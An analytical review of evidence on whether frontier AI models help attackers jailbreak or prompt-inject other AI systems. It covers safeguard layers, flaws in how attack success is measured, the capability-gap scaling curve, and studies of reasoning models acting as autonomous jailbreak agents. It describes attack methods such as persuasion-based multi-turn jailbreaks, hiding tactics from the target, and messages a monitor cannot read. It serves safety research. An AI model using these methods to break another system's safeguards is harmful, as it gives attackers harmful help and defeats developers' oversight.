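# Do Frontier AI Models Help Attackers Break Other AI Systems' Safeguards?

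## What it means for one AI system to help break another's safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models. These models can write software, explain laboratory methods and find security flaws, and criminals could also use some of these abilities. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are technical measures to stop a model from giving harmful help or obeying hostile instructions.

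People have bypassed safeguards by hand for years. An attacker can now also use a second AI system to do it. One model (the attacker model) produces the attack, and another model or product (the target model) receives it. Much of the published evidence on how well this works comes from red-teaming, which means authorized attacks on a system to find its weaknesses.

### The layers around a deployed model

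Large developers stack several safeguards because they expect each one to fail sometimes. Security engineers call this defence in depth, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this approach for Claude Fable 5, which the company launched in June 2026.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. The layer around it consists of safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that read the model's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic trained its first "Constitutional Classifiers" on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computing. In the newer version, a probe that needs little computing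 reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) in every conversation. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which looks at the question and answer together. This version adds only about 1% more computing.

Other controls apply to the account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's Astra model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. Finally, the developer searches past traffic for patterns of misuse and patches the jailbreaks it finds. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper updates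 its model and classifiers every 24 hours.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards into system safeguards (refusals and classifiers), access safeguards (which keep attackers out) and maintenance safeguards (which keep the others working over time). An attacker model mostly works on the message. It may write a request that gets past refusal training and a classifier, but the wording does little against an identity check. Automated attackers are also effective largely because they make many attempts, which is likely to get an account banned. Laboratory tests against a bare model include neither identity checks nor account bans.

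Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model (the learned numbers that make up the model). The UK AI Security Institute points out that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusal training, producing what people call an unlocked model. Whoever runs the copy can also switch off any classifiers, and the developer cannot patch it. Nobody needs a frontier model's help to get harmful answers from an open-weight model, so for that purpose the help could matter only against models that a company hosts itself.

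### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and classifier evasion

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour, so testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a domain. Definitions of "universal" differ. Clymer and colleagues require an automatic or trivially easy transformation that turns any question into one the model answers as if it had no restrictions. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's testing, defines a universal jailbreak as one that gets a user through a harmful process that needs many exchanges with the model.

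In a prompt injection, hostile instructions make a model act against its developer or user. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. A direct injection comes from the user, who tries to override the developer's instructions. An indirect injection comes from a web page, email, file or other material that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. The underlying weakness is that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, compares this flaw to the one behind decades of attacks on databases.

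The categories overlap (NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks), but they differ in the attacker's access to the target. A jailbreaker needs an account on the target, but someone who writes an indirect injection doesn't, so identity checks and bans do little to stop them. Such an attacker also gains little if the target runs on open weights, because someone else is running it.

Classifier evasion means getting content past the separate system that screens it. This is the oldest of these problems; NIST traces research on fooling spam filters back to 2004. An attacker targeting a chatbot guarded by a classifier typically has to evade the classifier and jailbreak the model in the same exchange.

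### What the attacker model does, and what it can see

In the simplest arrangement, an ordinary model writes attack messages and revises them when they fail. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran jailbreak attacks written by models on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. Anyone with access to a model that will write such attacks could attempt something similar.

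A developer can also train a model specifically to attack other models. Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-Red by rewarding it for successful attacks on a varied group of defending models that were improving at the same time. The training used computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, so most criminals could not make an exact copy.

A model can also help by doing the research. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent worked on attack algorithms, which are programs that automatically search for inputs that get past a model's safeguards. Somebody else could later run the resulting software without access to the model that designed it, so cutting off that access would not undo the help.

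How well these attacks work depends on what the attacker can see of the target. An attacker with black-box access sees only the system's responses, as an ordinary customer does. White-box access includes the weights and internal calculations, so software can work out which changes to an input would help instead of guessing. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. Published studies do not always fit either extreme. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's access as black-box, with a limited number of queries, but it often received the probabilities that the target assigned to each piece of text, and sometimes a full record of what the target did. An outsider attacking a commercial product would often get less information. White-box research is still relevant to closed models because an attack built on one model sometimes works on another.

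### Why attack success rates from different studies don't line up

The standard score is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows why rankings based on this rate are usually unsound.

The number of attempts strongly affects whether an attack succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that an earlier study had given its own method 392 responses per request and a rival method only one, and had reported success rates of 89% and 31%. They also took plain requests from a published set and put each one, with no jailbreak, to a small, older Llama 2 model 50 times. For 83% of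 the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best specialised jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had scored 88% on the same model, though success was judged slightly differently.

According to a widely repeated figure from the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when given 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the success rate would be about 7% per attempt.

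Test requests also vary in whether they break the target's rules. One study filed ten of its requests under forbidden political activities; Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. A person, or more often another model, then judges whether each attack succeeded. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a fraction *t* of real successes and wrongly counts a fraction *f* of failures as successes, the reported rate will on average be *t*α + *f*(1 − α). Suppose an attack breaks each of two targets half the time, and the judge is right in 80% of cases on both. The reported rates can still be 60% for one and 46% for the other, if the judge makes more false alarms than misses on the first and more misses than false alarms on the second.

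The most useful experiments for this question are therefore those where a single team changes the attacker and keeps the target, requests, number of attempts and judge the same. Even then, the judge may rate one style of attack as successful more readily than another.

Some testers instead record how long a jailbreak takes. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on one system, and over seven hours on a system released six months later. Davies calls this "a pretty rough metric", and it also varies with the subject. Jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. But the measure suits this question fairly well, because an attacker model might save experts time.

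### Uplift depends on the alternative

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with a given model than with their best alternative, but the term is also used more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several competing meanings, some specific to misuse and some covering any gain in human performance. It recommends specifying the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual (what people would have used instead).

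For a long time, the usual baseline for measuring how much an AI model helps was a person with a search engine. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed), sets out that comparison. A later biology study by the institute used it and found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol compared with a group that had only the internet. This baseline is weak for attacks on AI safeguards because, although the attacker might be an unaided novice, they might also hire a human expert, run existing attack software, or use a weaker or open-weight model.

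In a hypothetical test, a novice breaks a target in 20% of cases unaided, 55% with an open-weight model, and 60% with a frontier model. The frontier model adds 40 percentage points compared with no help, but only 5 compared with the open-weight model. Both figures are correct, but the uplift is 5 points if the novice could easily have downloaded the open-weight model. In November 2025, the International AI Safety Report put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a study that leaves them out should explain why.

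The 5-point gap is also much harder to measure than the 40-point gap. To tell 60% from 55% with the usual statistical confidence, a study needs about 1,500 test cases per model. With 100 per model, chance alone would often produce a gap that size. A couple of dozen are enough to detect the 40-point gap. Small studies will therefore tend to miss the smaller gap, which matters more, even when they find the larger one.

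A frontier model can improve more than an attacker's success rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes gains in the probability of success, the number of attacks someone can launch, and the ability to target more valuable and better-defended victims. The frontier model in the example might raise the success rate by 5 points and also let one person attack fifty systems in the time it used to take to attack one.

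Baselines also change over time. In a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been a serious gain for an attacker in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. The same finding would give an attacker nothing today, because every scanner detects it.

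### From a broken safeguard to harm

Breaking a safeguard does no harm by itself. Any harm depends on what the system can then do. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. After the US government learned of their report, it put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic then tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from less capable models.

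A jailbreak can also make the target model's answers worse. Some of the attacks that Anthropic tried on its classifiers cut the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, from 74% to as low as 32%, though others lowered it less. The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the target can access. An agent that only summarises web pages can mislead its user, while one with access to email and files can leak them.

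"Meaningful" help needs a definition, and developers' own documents don't reliably give one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one framework for setting its thresholds at "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material. Here, help counts as meaningful if the frontier model improves on the attacker's next-best option, the improvement holds against defences in real use, including classifiers and account bans, and the model lowers the cost or skill needed enough to change who can attack. A model that makes an expert jailbreaker slightly faster fails the last condition, but one that lets a novice do what took the UK institute's specialists seven hours would meet it, even if the success rate stayed the same.

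## Experiments that vary the attacker's capability

If more capable models are better attackers, attacks should succeed more often when researchers switch to a stronger attacker and change nothing else. Panfilov and colleagues tested this with 22 attacker models. Researchers had already been using models to attack other models for some years. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* credits Perez and colleagues (2022) with using a larger model for automated red-teaming, and later methods let the attacker see the target's response and try again. But most of these studies used a lightly safeguarded attacker such as Vicuna-13B, because safety-trained models tend to refuse the task.

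*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, the first version of the paper, came out in May 2025 and covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs and two published attack methods, PAIR and Crescendo. The February 2026 revision, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, covers more than 600 pairs and four published methods, and replaces "Laws" in the title with "Trends".

### How the experiment worked

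Panfilov and colleagues used open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families as attackers. They removed each model's refusal training so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of skill, then measured its general ability. They used closed models from Google and OpenAI only as targets.

Each attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A request counted as broken if a classifier that played no part in the attack judged any attempt successful. For each pair of attacker and target, the team kept the result of the most successful attack method. All targets ran with the same safety instructions, originally written for Llama 2, and with these they rarely answered the requests when asked plainly.

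Taking the best method and the best of 25 attempts measures how well a patient attacker does if nobody bans them. It is weak evidence of how well someone does who gets only two or three tries. Each pair was also tested on only fifty requests, so a true success rate of 50% could easily be measured as anything from 36% to 64%. The trends across hundreds of pairs are much more reliable than the result for any single pair.

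### Better models were better attackers

The measure of general ability was MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. Averaged over all targets, attack success rose roughly in a straight line with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score. The rank correlation between the two was high, though the revised paper gives it as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another (a value of 1 would mean that ranking the attackers by exam score and by attack success gave the same order). The first version had 0.84 throughout, so the lower number is probably left over from it.

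The result, however, rests on 22 attackers, not 600 independent observations. Several are the same model in different sizes. Within such a family, exam scores, writing ability, skill at following long instructions and size all increase together, so the experiment can't show which of them makes the attacks work.

Panfilov and colleagues compared attack success with scores on different parts of MMLU-Pro and found that the social-science parts, including psychology, predicted success better than the science and engineering parts. They suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion and psychological insight, as human con artists do, and that developers should measure those abilities as carefully as they measure knowledge of chemistry. They may be right, but a model that does well in one subject usually does well in all of them, and the correlations were high for all subjects. A psychology exam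 is also a rather indirect measure of persuasiveness.

Another of their experiments separated writing attacks from judging them. Inside the attack loop, a model also has to score the target's answers. The team kept two fairly weak attackers fixed and gave them better and better judges. Success barely changed when all 25 attempts were counted, but the stronger judges were better at choosing the single most promising attempt. An expert attacker could make that choice without help, while a novice who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one might need a capable judge to know whether the attack had worked.

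Feedback seems to help a given attacker model more when it contains information the model couldn't otherwise get. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) compared criticism of failed attacks on AI agents from a separate model with criticism from the session under attack. The session gave more useful criticism because it had access to its own observations, constraints and reasoning. When the researchers took the reasoning away, later attack success fell by 6% to 17%. However, the session was worse than a separate attacker at writing the next attempt.

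### The capability-gap curve

An attacker's success depends on both its own capability and the target's. Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers did well against weaker targets, but their success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They described this relationship with a curve based on the capability gap between the two models.

The curve uses logits. The logit of a proportion *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. It is zero when *p* is 0.5, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. If the attacker answers a fraction *a* of MMLU-Pro questions correctly and the target a fraction *t*, the capability gap δ is

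δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)

and the fitted curve is

logit(*S*) = *k*δ + *b*

Here *S* is the attack success rate. The slope *k* determines how fast success rises as the attacker becomes more capable relative to the target, and the intercept *b* determines how often an attack works when the two models are equally capable. Each target has its own *k* and *b*. A target with heavy safety training has a lower *b*, so an attacker needs a larger capability advantage to reach the same success rate. The median values in the first version are *k* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.7.

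If an attacker scores 0.62, about the level of the strongest one in the study, and the target also scores 0.62, the gap is zero, the logit of *S* is −0.7, and *S* is 33%. If the target scores only 0.40, the gap is 0.49 − (−0.41) = 0.90, so the logit of *S* is 1.5 × 0.90 − 0.7, or about 0.64, and *S* is 66%. If the target scores 0.85, the gap is −1.25 and the attacker succeeds 7% of the time.

In terms of odds, the formula divides the attacker's odds of a correct exam answer by the target's, raises that ratio to the power 1.5 and halves the result to get the odds of a successful attack. Doubling the attacker's odds of a correct answer therefore multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 2.8.

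A better attack method also moves the curve, but its slope stays almost the same. With the same number of queries, PAIR did better overall than Crescendo, although Crescendo did better on the more robust targets. Crescendo had looked stronger when its inventors introduced it. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the inventors' use of GPT-4 as the attacker, which fits their own main result.

The strongest evidence for the curve is that a version fitted to targets from the Qwen 2.5 family came close to predicting the results for closed reasoning models, which were not used in the fitting. But all of those closed models outscored every attacker, so the test covered only the part of the curve where success is low anyway. They also came from companies that spend heavily on safety training, so the low success against them could be due to that training rather than to their capability.

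Three early Llama models resisted attacks far more often than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left outliers like these out of the general trend. They conclude that MMLU-Pro is a poor proxy for the defensive ability of these models, and that heavy safety training can keep a model robust even against much stronger attackers. Both conclusions seem fair, but they mean that the curve works only for targets with ordinary safety training, and nobody can tell from a new target's MMLU-Pro score whether its training was ordinary.

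### The forecast that human attackers will fall behind

Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to predict how often people will succeed at jailbreaking models by hand as the models improve. They treated a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. With the median coefficients, the human's predicted success rate is 49% against a target that scores 0.85, 14% against one that scores 0.95, and 4% against one that scores 0.98. Manual red-teaming would then stop being a useful safety test, and developers would have to depend on automated attackers. The decline would come sooner if future models had safeguards as strong as those of the early Llama models.

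The forecast is least reliable where it changes fastest. As the target's exam score rises from 0.95 to 0.98, predicted attack success falls by more than two thirds, because logits magnify small differences near the top of the scale. A few wrong entries in the answer key could matter as much there as a real improvement in the target. The 0.898 is also an unrealistic score for a person, since hardly anyone could reach it in law, physics and medicine at once, and many good jailbreakers would presumably fail all three.

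The simulated attackers also differed from people in starting afresh on every request. A human who finds a weakness while working on one request will try it on the next, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge. The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, such as the one that took the UK AI Security Institute's specialists over seven hours to develop and then worked across a whole domain. Davies reports that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried by December 2025, and that its methods became more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. His account suggests that the forecast is wrong to assume that professional attackers don't improve.

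A large public contest supports the same conclusion. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. Some attempts succeeded against every model. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate per attempt, with no sign that the contestants were running out of ideas.

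The success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They look low because they are rates per attempt, while the curve gives the success rate after as many as 25, so they don't show that humans are already losing. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, 0.5% would become about 12% after 25 attempts, and 8.5% would become 89%. Contestants also knew more than most real attackers would, including the full conversation up to the point of attack and the exact action they had to trigger. The contest can't confirm or refute the forecast, but it does show that a few hundred motivated people could still break the best-defended model in the contest.

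### What the curve implies for a frontier attacker

Much of the paper's focus is on the human forecast, but the same formula also applies when frontier models are the attackers. It depends only on the capability gap between attacker and target, so if both improve in step, the predicted success rate stays at 33%.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a frontier model at 0.88 attacks another frontier model at 0.88. The curve gives a success rate of 33%. An up-to-date open-weight model at 0.85 would succeed 25% of the time, and an old one at 0.62 only 5%. The frontier attacker's uplift is 28 percentage points over the old model and 8 over the up-to-date one. On this reading the frontier model does help, but most of what it adds would soon be available to anyone as a free download. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should retest the systems they have already deployed when someone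 releases a much stronger open-weight model.

Applying these findings to 2026 frontier models requires a long extrapolation, because no attacker in the study resembles one. The strongest attacker scored about 0.62 on the exam, lower than the closed models that served as targets. The linear relationship between exam score and attack success could become steeper or flatter for more capable attackers.

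Beyond a certain point, a more capable model may add little to an attacker's success. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) tests an automated agent that attacks AI coding assistants, using three underlying models with the same settings. The agent succeeded in 58% of cases with Llama 3.3 70B, 72% with GPT-4o-mini and 74% with GPT-4o. The paper concludes that a stronger model makes a better attacker. But more than a third of the Llama model's tool calls failed because of formatting errors, compared with almost none for the other two. Between those two, which could both operate the tools, the gap in success was less than two percentage points before rounding. This looks more like a minimum requirement than a steady improvement with capability, though three models are too few to settle it.

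The line could also steepen, or attack success could stop tracking general ability. The curve uses MMLU-Pro scores as a proxy for attack skill, but training can change one without a matching change in the other. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this for persuasion. Larger models changed more people's minds about political issues, but training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger, and small open-weight models with that training could rival much bigger ones. Persuading a voter is a different task from persuading a chatbot, but if Panfilov and colleagues are right that attackers succeed through persuasion, a modest model with the right training might beat a frontier model without it. They acknowledge this limitation but note that attackers trained against one target have often done poorly against newer ones.

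Wallace and colleagues found that attackers, including OpenAI's specially trained GPT-Red, succeeded more often when they could use more computing power on each attack. An exam score doesn't reflect how much computing power an attacker is willing to use.

A direct replication would test the current frontier models, with the effect of refusals removed, against the same targets as the best open-weight models and with the same number of attempts. Outsiders can't remove refusal training from a closed model, so only its developer can run the cleanest version of this experiment.

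### Whether more capable targets are harder to break

Researchers disagree about how closely a target's capability predicts its resistance to attack. In the first version of Panfilov and colleagues' paper, the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell as the target's exam score rose. A curve fitted to this trend, excluding the early Llama models, explained 80% of the variation (R² = 0.80). Davies presents data in which capability explains about 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097). His team has seen no evidence that improvement comes mainly from smarter models understanding the situation well enough not to be fooled, which he recalls people once expected.

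His figure comes from an earlier contest, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, across 44 simulated settings and 22 models. The organisers collected the best attacks, replayed them against 19 models, and compared each model's average failure rate with its score on the science test GPQA. More capable models failed slightly less often, with many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness.

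The later contest, with 13 models, gave almost the same result. Dziemian and colleagues report a correlation of −0.31 between science score and attack success (R² of about 0.096), which they call weak and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). With only 13 models, a non-significant result was very likely. The standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data fit a fairly strong protective effect about as well as no effect. The contests do show that a customer can't judge whether a model is safe to deploy from a capability score alone.

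These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the experiments covered different ranges of capability. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from models small enough to run on a phone to OpenAI's o3, a range wide enough for capability to make a large difference. The contests compared models that were all near the frontier at the time. Their capabilities differed much less, so the results depended largely on how much each company had invested in defence.

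Comparisons within one developer's range of models fit this explanation. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attackers succeeded in 1.3% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, so the success rate fell as the models became more capable. However, Haiku ran with its reasoning mode on and the other two with it off, so capability wasn't the only difference. The pattern didn't hold across developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

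Small models from different companies can differ even more. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, found that attacks compromised Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 41.9% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4%. Resisting attacks made Haiku less useful, though. Under attack, the share of its work that the judge accepted fell from 75% to 53%. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures robustness by estimating how much an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models.

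The tasks also differed. HarmBench requests are openly harmful, and a smarter model may be better at recognising them in disguise. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the injected instruction asked for something close to the agent's ordinary work, such as marking an important email as read, so a better understanding of the world may not help the agent much in spotting it. The measures of success differed too. Panfilov and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether an answer was harmful, while the contest mostly checked whether the agent had both taken the action and kept the user from noticing. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, reports that studies often leave the criterion for harm unstated, but both of these studies state what they counted.

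Upgrading a system's main model but not the weaker model that monitors it may make the whole system easier to attack. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a capable model and an attacker may be able to exchange messages that the monitor can't understand.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports a white-box method, which requires access to the target's weights, that broke all 40 of the open-weight models tested, from 12 families. The attack usually needed more computation against larger models, but their greater capability did not prevent it. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average rose from about 2 rounds of computation for the smallest model to 56 for the largest. In other families, some larger models broke sooner than smaller ones.

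The evidence favours a modest version of the target-side trend, in which a more capable model is probably harder to break if safety training is similar and the attacker is limited to ordinary conversation. Developers' choices about defence can easily outweigh that advantage, and the contests suggest that they often do among frontier models. The target's *b*, the part of the formula that depends on its defences, therefore deserves at least as much attention as the gap when estimating how much a frontier attacker helps.

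### Attacks that carry over, and what they gain

An attack that breaks one model can also work on others. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the contest. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, reports a similar asymmetry for several automated methods, including PAIR. Attacks written against one model sometimes succeeded more often on a less protected one. The survey concludes that weaker models without comparable safeguards face a higher risk once attackers have access to advanced models.

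An attacker's ability is a weaker guide to the damage it can do when its attacks can be reused. If a strong attacker finds one attack that works on a well-defended model, people with much weaker tools could reuse it against many others. The capability-gap experiment counts an attacker's success only against the model it was attacking. A frontier model that succeeds only slightly more often than an open-weight one might still matter a good deal if the additional attacks it finds also work on other models. We can't tell whether they do from the average success rates in Panfilov and colleagues' paper.

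Jailbreaking a more capable target is also more useful to the attacker. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic's Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Performance fell more on tasks that needed reasoning than on tasks that needed only recall. Zhu and colleagues advise developers of frontier models not to count on a jailbreak making the model much less useful to the attacker. A falling success rate against stronger targets is therefore only partly reassuring, because each success gives the attacker a more capable model that keeps most of its performance.

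## Ordinary models used as attackers, and whether they will agree to attack

Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusal training from all their attacker models before testing them, but an ordinary customer gets a model with that training in place. How much such a model helps an attacker depends on how well it attacks and whether it will agree to try.

### Four reasoning models against nine targets

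In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four unmodified reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Reasoning models work through a problem in a scratchpad before they answer. The nine targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. A preprint came out in 2025, and *Nature Communications* published the final version in February 2026.

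The attacker received written instructions on how to run the conversation, along with one of 70 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, poison and weapons. It then talked to the target for ten turns with no human help. Every attacker tried every request on every target, which produced 25,200 replies.

Three AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also an attacker and a target, which could have biased the scores. But the researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and their averages closely matched the judges'. The researchers couldn't check whether every harmful answer was correct, so a top score means only that the answer looked usable.

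As a control, the team put the 70 requests to the targets directly. The average harm score across targets was below 0.5. Even DeepSeek-V3, which gave the most maximum-harm answers, gave them to only three requests. Because the direct requests mostly failed, the team could attribute the harmful answers to the conversations. The direct test was also a poor predictor of which targets would resist the conversational attacks. Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average harm score when asked directly, but it was by far the most resistant target in conversation.

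### What the 97% means

The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a maximum-harm answer at least once, from any of the nine targets in response to any of the four attackers. It is not the share of attacks that worked. Each request had 360 chances to succeed, with ten replies for each of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. If replies were independent, a success rate of only 1% per reply would produce at least one maximum-harm answer for about 97% of requests.

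Few replies reached the maximum score. The rate was 7.89% in cybercrime, the area with the most successes, and 2.31% in drugs and substance abuse, the area with the fewest.

The results for each attacker are more informative, although a request still counts as broken if any one of the nine targets gave a maximum-harm answer. The confidence intervals come from Hagendorff and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

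| Attacker | Requests broken on at least one target | 95% confidence interval | Average harm score per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 81% to 95% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 77% to 93% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 60% to 81% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 7% to 23% | 0.55 |

The top two attackers differ by two requests out of 70, so their order means little, but Qwen3's failure is far too large to be due to chance.

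The targets differed even more than the attackers. At least one attacker got a maximum-harm answer from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, from GPT-4o on 61.43%, from OpenAI's o4-mini on 34.29%, and from Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86%, which is two requests. Claude refused in about half of its replies and DeepSeek-V3 in about 4%. Developers have since released several generations of newer models, so these rates describe the models available in 2025.

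### Reasoning, secrecy and staying in role

All four attackers in the preprint were reasoning models, so it could not show whether reasoning made the attacks work. For the journal version, the team gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, and ran it on a random subset of the requests. Only 4 of 900 target replies reached the maximum score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to a high success rate.

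One extra attacker can't support so strong a conclusion. V3 and DeepSeek-R1 make a fairly good comparison, since DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model. But the researchers had refined their instructions in extensive pretesting, presumably with reasoning models, so the wording may not have suited V3. V3's attacks also produced a higher average harm score than those of one reasoning model, Qwen3 235B (0.89 compared with 0.55).

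Qwen3 failed mostly because it revealed its tactics to the target, despite instructions to hide them. It often listed the questions it was about to ask or explained its strategy. It also strayed from its role as attacker and began trying to prevent the jailbreak. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) includes a similar failure by the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, which surrounded its attack with commentary that revealed the purpose. Size and general ability are not enough if a model can't hide its tactics for ten turns.

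Some of Qwen3's trouble may have come from its safety training rather than a lack of skill, since a model that switches to the defending side is doing roughly what its developer would want. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for this. Franco used an unlocked Qwen3 model about a seventh of the size to attack Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and its most successful method worked on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests, respectively. The two studies aren't directly comparable because Franco used different attack software, requests and judges. Still, the smaller model had some success against much newer targets than the ones that defeated the larger Qwen3.

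The other attackers differed in what they did once the target had given a harmful answer. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to go on, citing ethical concerns. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and stopped asking. Grok 3 Mini kept pressing for more detail, which explains why it had the highest average harm score even though R1 succeeded on slightly more requests.

Hagendorff and colleagues did not test human attackers, so their results can't show how much these models would help a person. They nevertheless argue that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. In their pretesting, however, the attacking model did not seem able to succeed when its instructions contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The instructions that worked suggested persuasive strategies, and the attacking models mostly used those and showed little creativity. Much of the expertise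 was therefore in the instructions. A novice who got hold of good instructions could probably use them, but one without them would have had a harder time.

The paper also warns of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models weakens the safeguards of earlier ones. Four attackers from roughly the same period can't establish a trend across generations, and the capability-gap curve is better evidence for it. The attack weakened when the team added a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received, with only 5 of 900 replies to DeepSeek-R1 reaching the maximum score. The researchers did not measure whether the reminder made the targets less useful to ordinary customers.

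### Persuading a model to attack

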